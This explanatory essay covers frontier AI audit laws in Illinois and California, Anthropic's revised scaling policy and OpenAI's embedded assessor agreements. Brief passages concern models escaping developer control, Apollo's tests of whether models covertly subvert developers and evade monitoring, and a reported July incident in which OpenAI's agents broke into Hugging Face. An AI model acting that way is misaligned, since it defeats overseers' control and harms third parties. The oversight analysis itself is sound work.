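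The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Some other duties, including whistleblower protection, start a year earlier, according to another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

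Every year, an auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and its related duties, such as publishing summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, but need not decide whether its models are safe. Public authorities set the pollution limits for Gujarat's factories under national law, whereas an AI developer in Illinois will write much of the standard that the auditor applies. A developer with a vague framework may therefore pass more easily than one that made demanding promises.

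The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material at the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must explain any significant failures to comply, describe the evidence and methods, disclose conflicts of interest and name the people involved.

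Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. The state also receives a redacted copy. The Act does not clearly entitle the state to the full report, although it exempts any full copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests.

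Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but cannot make the fee depend on the findings. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety. However, no agency licenses them or approves the developer's choice.

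A developer that has no audit, makes false statements about its risks or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company the audit duty covers. It is also no more than the lowest estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, so a developer might save money by paying the penalty instead of for a thorough audit. Bad publicity would probably deter a developer more than the penalty.

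An honest audit could also give the attorney general evidence that a developer had failed to follow its framework, so the developer has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that files a false report.

### What changes when every developer needs an audit

When audits are voluntary, refusing one may suggest that a developer is careless. Suppose six developers are careful and four are careless, and audits are cheap and accurate. The six careful developers will volunteer, and customers can infer that the other four are careless. The inference is less reliable if a careful developer might also refuse, for example because it worries about trade secrets or cannot afford the audit.

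A legal requirement removes this source of information, because from 2028 having had an audit will show only that a large developer obeyed the law. But the public will also get reports on developers that would otherwise have refused an audit. A developer can still show that it is careful by doing more than the law requires, for example by hiring a notoriously strict auditor, giving the auditor deeper access or publishing the report with few redactions.

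The value of the reports depends on how developers choose their auditors. In an invented example, 50 developers comply with their frameworks and 50 don't. Strict and lenient auditors both pass every developer that complies, but a strict auditor also passes one in ten of those that don't, while a lenient auditor passes eight in ten. The table shows how much readers can learn from a pass if they cannot tell which auditors are lenient.

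| Auditors chosen | Developers that pass | Share of them that comply |
|---|---|---|
| All developers use a strict auditor | 55 | 91% |
| Non-compliant developers switch to a lenient auditor | 90 | 56% |

Without an audit, a reader would know that half of all developers comply. When non-compliant developers can shop for an auditor, a pass adds very little to that.

Compliant developers lose too, because their reports no longer distinguish them from developers that don't comply. If readers knew which auditors were lenient, compliant developers would avoid them, and hiring a lenient auditor would become a warning sign. The Illinois requirement to name the audit staff and describe their methods should help readers identify lenient auditors. But readers will have only a few reports a year to learn from, and may not find out that an auditor missed something until there is an accident.

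### California's voluntary system

SB 813 is one of the two California laws on AI auditing that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, though some published accounts say it failed. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system it creates as voluntary.

By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organizations that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent facts in their reports. Developers do not have to hire one of these organizations, but those that do can pay it the market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

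| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Factory | Researchers, at random | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays? | Factory | Central fund | Developer | Developer |
| Can pay depend on the result? | Factories could arrange this | Only on accuracy | No | No |
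| Who vets auditors? | Regulator | Regulator | No agency | State agency |
| Must anyone repeat the auditor's tests? | No | Yes, for 20% of readings | No | No |

California's developers can therefore shop for an auditor, but the state will be able to remove a designated organization that proves too lenient. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over its auditors, yet false reporting was still widespread. The power is of little use unless the state checks auditors' work.

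An early version of SB 813 would have given developers more reason to seek a lenient auditor. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not settle the case.

A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). After that, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers, and the public can report them for misconduct. Auditors must not have relationships that impair their independence, and they cannot seek or accept a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the official summary of the final version mentions only the period of the audit. An auditor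 who hopes to join the developer later has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody discusses the job until the audit is over.

### Paying auditors from a common fund

A regulator could adapt Gujarat's new system by charging AI developers a fee, pooling the money and assigning auditors itself. Weil would instead leave the choice of auditor to insurers. Illinois already has a way to collect the fee, because its law makes large frontier developers share the state's costs of administering the Act. If five developers each needed a $2 million audit every year, the fund would need $10 million a year. An equal share would be 0.4% of revenue even for a developer with only $500 million in revenue.

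Pooling the money would not stop auditor shopping if developers could still choose their auditors. But if the official who runs the fund assigns auditors instead, they become dependent on that official. They might adjust their reports to please an official who wanted the industry to look safe or was hostile to a particular company. Drawing lots among qualified auditors would limit the official's influence.

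The fee would be harder to set for AI developers than in Gujarat, where most of the factories were in the same industry and one rate could cover a typical audit. A developer with dozens of internal models costs much more to audit than one with a single product. If the fee were the same for both, the larger developer's auditor would have to cut corners or lose money.

Repeat measurements would also be harder to adapt to AI. The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points in the factory and with the same equipment. A second AI team could rerun an auditor's tests and check a sample of the same records, but the developer would have to save the exact version the auditor tested, including its filters and tools, because a system can change substantially in ten days. The second team would also need to run each test many times, since a model can give different answers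 to the same question.

But it would be difficult to check judgements this way, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If auditors' pay depended on matching the second team's test results, they might put most of their effort into the tests and neglect the harder questions. Two teams could also agree because they used the same flawed method.

### Whether there are enough auditors to assign

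One objection to assigning auditors is that few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (April 2025) described outside audits of AI systems as a recent development. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. Its witness said a register without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal.

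Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. AI has far fewer auditors, and some of them specialize. Assigning them by lottery could waste their expertise, for example by sending SecureBio, which specializes in biology, to inspect a developer's network security.

This is a good argument against drawing a single name from a list of all auditors, but it only weakly supports letting developers choose, because developers in Illinois will have to hire from the same small group in 2028. A regulator could divide the audit into parts, such as biology, cybersecurity and management, and draw lots among the organizations qualified for each part. Even if only two organizations qualified for a part, neither could win the work by being lenient.

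Without standards, a regulator would also find it harder to decide which auditors belong on the list, but developers choosing their own auditors would face the same difficulty and have less reason to want a strict one. Repeat tests would gradually provide evidence about which auditors were reliable, as the colleges' readings did in Gujarat.

The small number of developers may be a bigger problem than the small number of auditors. An auditor in Gujarat had many possible clients, so offending one factory mattered little. An AI evaluator may depend on a few developers for research contracts and early access to models. Even if a fund paid for the audit, the evaluator might not want to offend a company that provides much of its other income. A regulator could bar auditors from other paid work for the developers they audit, but some evaluators would then refuse to take part unless the fund offered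 them enough steady work to replace that income.

Illinois could start with a smaller change that needs fewer experts. Developers would keep choosing their main auditors, and the state would assign a second team to re-test a random fifth of the audits. With five developers, that would mean about one re-test a year. But auditors would still gain future business by being lenient, so the state would also need to penalize false reports. For the auditor in the example with $800,000 of future profit at stake, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million, more than the Act's maximum penalty for a developer.

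## Anthropic's safety policy: what a public promise reveals

Outsiders can also judge a developer by whether it keeps its promises. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one that depends on what its competitors do. Keeping a promise is only weak evidence that a developer is committed to safety, unless the developer had to give something up to keep it. A changed promise is harder to interpret, because committed and opportunistic developers can give the same reasons for the change.

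### From a firm pledge to a conditional one

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated that description.

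The policy matched safeguards to each model's abilities. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. The table draws on the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

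| Effective date | Version | Main change for this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | 1.0 | Original pledge |
| October 15, 2024 | 2.0 | Pledge kept, but full evaluations due every six months instead of three |
| March 31, 2025 | 2.1 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| May 14, 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
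| February 24, 2026 | 3.0 | Pledge replaced by company plans and separate recommendations for the industry |
| April 29, 2026 | 3.2 | An oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| July 8, 2026 | 3.4 | Narrower definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

Some of the changes before 2026 also loosened the policy. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to its models. It argued that criminals were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy from an employee.

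Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
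- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay if necessary to match their precautions.

Neither promise applies if several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to.

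### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. A report by the research organization RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

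Anthropic also argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. It says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does not remove the danger from another company's model. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Promises to stop only if others are careful work best when developers can check on each other, but developers know little more about their competitors' safeguards than an outside auditor does.

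The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, and so making it harder for developers and governments to trust each other in future. He credited the company with announcing the change openly before acting on it. In a second post, he described version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This warning weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means the original pledge was less firm than it sounded.

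*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, takes a position between the two. It argues that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### How much a kept promise teaches

The standard economic models of reputation come from two 1982 papers, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. In both, a chain store faces possible rivals in many towns. Cutting prices to drive out a rival loses money in that town, but rivals think there is a small chance that the store always does it anyway. An ordinary store therefore cuts prices early on so that rivals will mistake it for one that always does. It stops when it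 has few towns left to protect.

The same reasoning can be applied to a developer's safety promises. Suppose a developer is either committed, in which case it always keeps its promises, or opportunistic, in which case it keeps them only when that pays. Its type never changes. Observers start with a 20% belief that it is committed. If an opportunist would keep a certain promise with probability q, then after seeing the developer keep it, observers should believe it is committed with probability

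0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

If an opportunist would keep a promise 80% of the time (q = 80%), one kept promise raises the belief from 20% to about 24%. Five independent promises of this kind, all kept, raise it to about 43%, because an opportunist would keep all five about 33% of the time. A single kept promise that an opportunist would keep only 20% of the time raises the belief from 20% to about 56%. Observers would have to see eight promises of the first kind kept to learn more than they do from one of the second.

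This assumes that observers would notice a broken promise. If they missed half of all breaches, an opportunist would appear to keep the costly promise 60% of the time, and the belief would rise only to about 29%. Audits make kept promises more informative by catching more of the breaches.

An opportunist's behaviour also depends on how long it expects to benefit from a good reputation. Suppose keeping a promise costs a developer $300 million in lost sales, and its reputation for safety earns it $100 million a year that it would lose by breaking the promise. Ignoring interest, an opportunist keeps the promise if it expects to earn that money for more than three years. If keeping the promise costs $3 billion, the opportunist has to expect more than 30 years of that income. A developer can therefore build a good record by keeping cheap promises and still break the first expensive one.

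A company's incentives can change even if its type does not. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company could impair its judgment on decisions such as whether to delay a risky model.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect Anthropic's mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. So promises that Anthropic kept as a private company are weaker evidence of what it will do now.

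A developer may also be committed to some promises but not others. On the day version 3.0 took effect, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its usage rules, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Those rules barred using Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal activities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the clash among the company's costly choices. A company that loosened one promise while defending another would be hard to describe in a model with only two types of developer.

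### What makes a signal costly

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner distinguish four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, with no way to recover the money.
- **Installment costs:** agreeing to keep paying over time.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start but recovering some of the cost later, depending on what one does.

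The table applies these categories to what AI developers do. Many actions involve more than one kind of cost.

| Action | Main cost | Why an opportunist might do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy | Tying hands | It can rewrite the policy before a promise becomes expensive |
| Publishing regular risk reports | Installment | It writes the reports and decides what to leave out |
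| Pausing training | Sunk, since it cannot recover the time | It may need to fix a fault that threatens its own business |
| Delaying a release | Reducible, since some customers will wait | The product may not be ready, or computing power may be short |
| Giving outsiders access | Installment, and tying hands if they can publish freely | It can limit what they see, and a good review attracts customers |

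Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei's examples include delaying a model called Mythos, strictly filtering biological content and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, lists choices that suggest the opposite, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and version 3.0 itself. Amodei acknowledges that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of his examples. To use either list in the calculation above, observers would have to estimate how likely an opportunist was to make the same choices, and neither list contains that information.

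Anthropic's new safety goals are easier to check but less demanding. Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that the company grades itself on and can change. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This is useful work, but an opportunist might well have done it too, because Anthropic chose the goal, had moderate confidence of reaching it and judged the result.

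### What outside reviewers added to the risk reports

Version 3.0 also requires a risk report every three to six months. These reports take time to prepare and may reveal embarrassing facts, but readers have to trust the company's account of its own evidence. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined part of the February 2026 report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that Anthropic's conclusion about its models' ability to automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had already reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests.

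Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if, among other conditions, AI progress doubles in speed. The public version of the August report said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was true, but a reader could not tell from it whether Anthropic was far below the threshold or almost at it. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

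METR does not accept payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. For a separate study published on November 5, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

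Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

Giving METR this access was a more informative signal than publishing another report, because Anthropic could not control METR's conclusions and some of them were unwelcome. Version 3.4 requires outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic must also arrange a review, which may be private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval. They must have no financial interest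 in the company and can publish anything except confidential details. Amodei has also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded assessors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to do the same.

### What public ratings measure

Few customers have time to read risk reports, so some may rely on ratings instead. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic scored highest, with a C+.

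The experts relied mainly on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. They also had some outside evidence, such as independent tests of how products respond to harmful requests. But evidence about internal matters, such as how a company decides whether to release a model, came largely from the company itself. The index therefore measures what companies disclose better than it measures what they do. A careful but secretive developer may score badly, and a developer may get credit for an impressive policy before that policy has required it to give anything up.

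More indicators do not always provide more evidence. If five of them depend on the same risk report, an error in that report affects all five, unlike the five independent promises in the example above. Ratings can also go out of date quickly. The December grades covered a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced less than three months later.

### Opportunism, new information or competition

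A committed developer may break a promise after finding that it was a mistake, so a single breach does not prove that a developer is opportunistic. In the simplest model, a breach is proof because committed developers never break promises. Suppose observers put the chance that a developer is committed at 43%, and it then drops a promise that an opportunist would drop 80% of the time. How they should revise their estimate depends on how likely a committed developer would be to drop the promise too.

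| Chance that a committed developer would drop the promise | Belief that the developer is committed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 40% | 28% |
| 80% | 43% |

People who agree on everything Anthropic did can therefore still disagree about what it reveals. Someone who thinks a responsible company would have had to change the policy learns nothing from the change, while someone who thinks a responsible company would almost never have changed it loses most of their trust in Anthropic.

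The timing fits both views. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automating research. An honest company that expected to be unable to keep a promise would change it before it came due, and so would an opportunistic one.

Part of the change is explained by Anthropic's discovery that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. But Anthropic says it recognized in 2023 that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would help by the time those safeguards were needed. Competition was not new either, so the main change in its circumstances was that this help had not arrived. A company could have made the promise sincerely hoping for that help, or expecting never to have to keep it.

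Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy made clear that the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI sped up its research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. The change took effect on July 8, a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic had moved the threshold just as it was about to reach it. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating.

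On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. This counts against the view that it would always interpret its rules in its own favour. But investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of its prospectus, so even an opportunist would have had a strong reason to disclose this.

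Under the original pledge, Anthropic would have had to stop if it reached such a threshold without the required safeguards. It now promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its competitors are careful, and it decides for itself whether either condition is met.

Internal records could help explain why Anthropic changed its policy. An auditor could check when staff first concluded that the safeguards were unachievable, whether they had estimated the cost of a pause, and whether the directors considered less drastic changes. Anthropic's account would gain support if the technical evidence came first, and its critics' would if executives had decided on the change before anyone examined the evidence. The records might not be conclusive, because people can be sincerely persuaded by arguments that also suit their business. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the checks they propose for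 AI developers mostly do not address motives.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a new promise that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The 2023 pledge was specific enough for outsiders to notice when Anthropic weakened it. It would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken the new one, because it leaves open how much confidence is enough and who decides.

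## OpenAI's contracts with embedded assessors

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded assessors, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, whose assessors will see far more than the public but far less than an employee. Some of them can tell the public when OpenAI refuses a request. That right is most useful if outsiders can tell whether OpenAI is protecting a secret or hiding a failure.

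The pledges followed an attack in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei presented embedded evaluators as the first step in a plan to slow AI development, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The details took longer to settle, and in October Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

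### What the four agreements allow

OpenAI announced the agreements on November 16. Besides METR, the assessors are Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against the people in charge of them; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings.

Much of the assessors' work concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. They will study checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

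The table combines Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, statements by OpenAI and Apollo that thezvi quotes, and press reports. Dashes mark terms missing from these accounts.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
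| Length | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Payment | – | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | – |
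| Approval of assessors' staff | – | – | OpenAI must approve each person | – |
| Contact with employees | People OpenAI authorizes, though Apollo can suggest names | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
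| Unreleased models | Can test some | – | Can test at least one, but cannot publish the results | Can study internal models |
| Escalation of disputes | – | – | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | – |

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, compared with the four days SecureBio had with Astra. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results influence release decisions. But Transluce describes its access in the pilot as "not comparable" to an employee's.

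Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious problem in one of them, it would have to leave the problem out of its public report. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. The committee could act on the finding, but customers and rival developers would not know about it.

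METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI agrees to. It had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". The two have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not settled its scope.

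Goodfire's assignment is the hardest to regard as outside scrutiny. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This looks like contract work to thezvi, who also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that debugs a product is partly judging its own work when it reports on that product.

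Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit, because it checks four specific claims against non-public evidence:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

None of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and commitments, as thezvi points out. Illinois will require such an audit starting in 2028.

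### How the terms measure up

In its final report, Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If every assessor did this, readers could compare assessments instead of interpreting phrases such as "deep access".

METR published its own proposals in October. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

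OpenAI's agreements only partly meet these proposals. Transluce and Apollo can describe the limits on their work, and Apollo receives relevant code. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. None has access to Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work.

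Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also links the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary pact on safety controls that six technology companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

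The agreements may well satisfy the Accord, which promised independent assessments of safety controls, but they do not satisfy Altman's promise. An employee doing similar work would have Slack and could talk to colleagues without prior approval. A pilot is a reasonable way to start, but Altman had not said he would start with one.

### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about sharing architecture details because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries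 to share them after an internal review when a question is important enough.

Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR also separates this team from its other work, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects cannot see what the team sees. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets and makes the team less likely to soften a finding to help a colleague's project.

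Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

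According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic believes that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Its agreement with METR is clearly stronger than OpenAI's four agreements on access and freedom to publish. SecureBio's agreement allows less freedom to publish than Transluce's, since Transluce has editorial control over its report except for the redactions and the ban on discussing internal models.

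Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or end their access by letting a contract expire, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there.

### What a refusal reveals

Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An old economic argument suggests that publishing refusals could be nearly as effective as the power to force access, which Transluce lacks.

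Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that if a seller can prove how good its product is, buyers will take silence as bad news. Sellers with good products therefore disclose their quality, which makes the silence of the rest look even worse.

In a hypothetical example, developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its score, could prove it by opening its records, and wants outsiders to think it is as high as possible. If every developer kept its records closed, outsiders would assume that each had the average score, 50. Developers above 50 would gain by opening their records, so outsiders would conclude that the rest averaged 25. Developers between 25 and 50 would then open theirs, lowering the assumed average to 12.5. This would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by opening its records.

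Outsiders can reason this way only if they know that the developer refused a request. If an assessor had to keep refusals secret, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked a missing test or the assessor had never wanted to run it.

### When a refusal has an innocent cause

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how companies can keep bad news hidden despite this pressure. In his model, investors do not know whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Some managers with bad news therefore stay silent and hope investors will mistake them for managers with none.

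OpenAI can likewise give innocent reasons for refusing a request. Its agreement with Apollo lets it withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, summarizing a TechCrunch report. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but an outsider who hears only that OpenAI cited security cannot tell whether that was the real reason.

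To add this to the example, suppose a developer has an innocent reason to refuse with probability q, whatever its score, and always refuses when it has one. Other developers refuse if their score is below some threshold t. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between proving its score and refusing, so t has to equal the average score of everyone who refuses:

t = [50q + (1 − q)(t/100)(t/2)] / [q + (1 − q)(t/100)]

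The top of the fraction adds the scores of the two groups that refuse, and the bottom is their share of all developers. Solving for t gives

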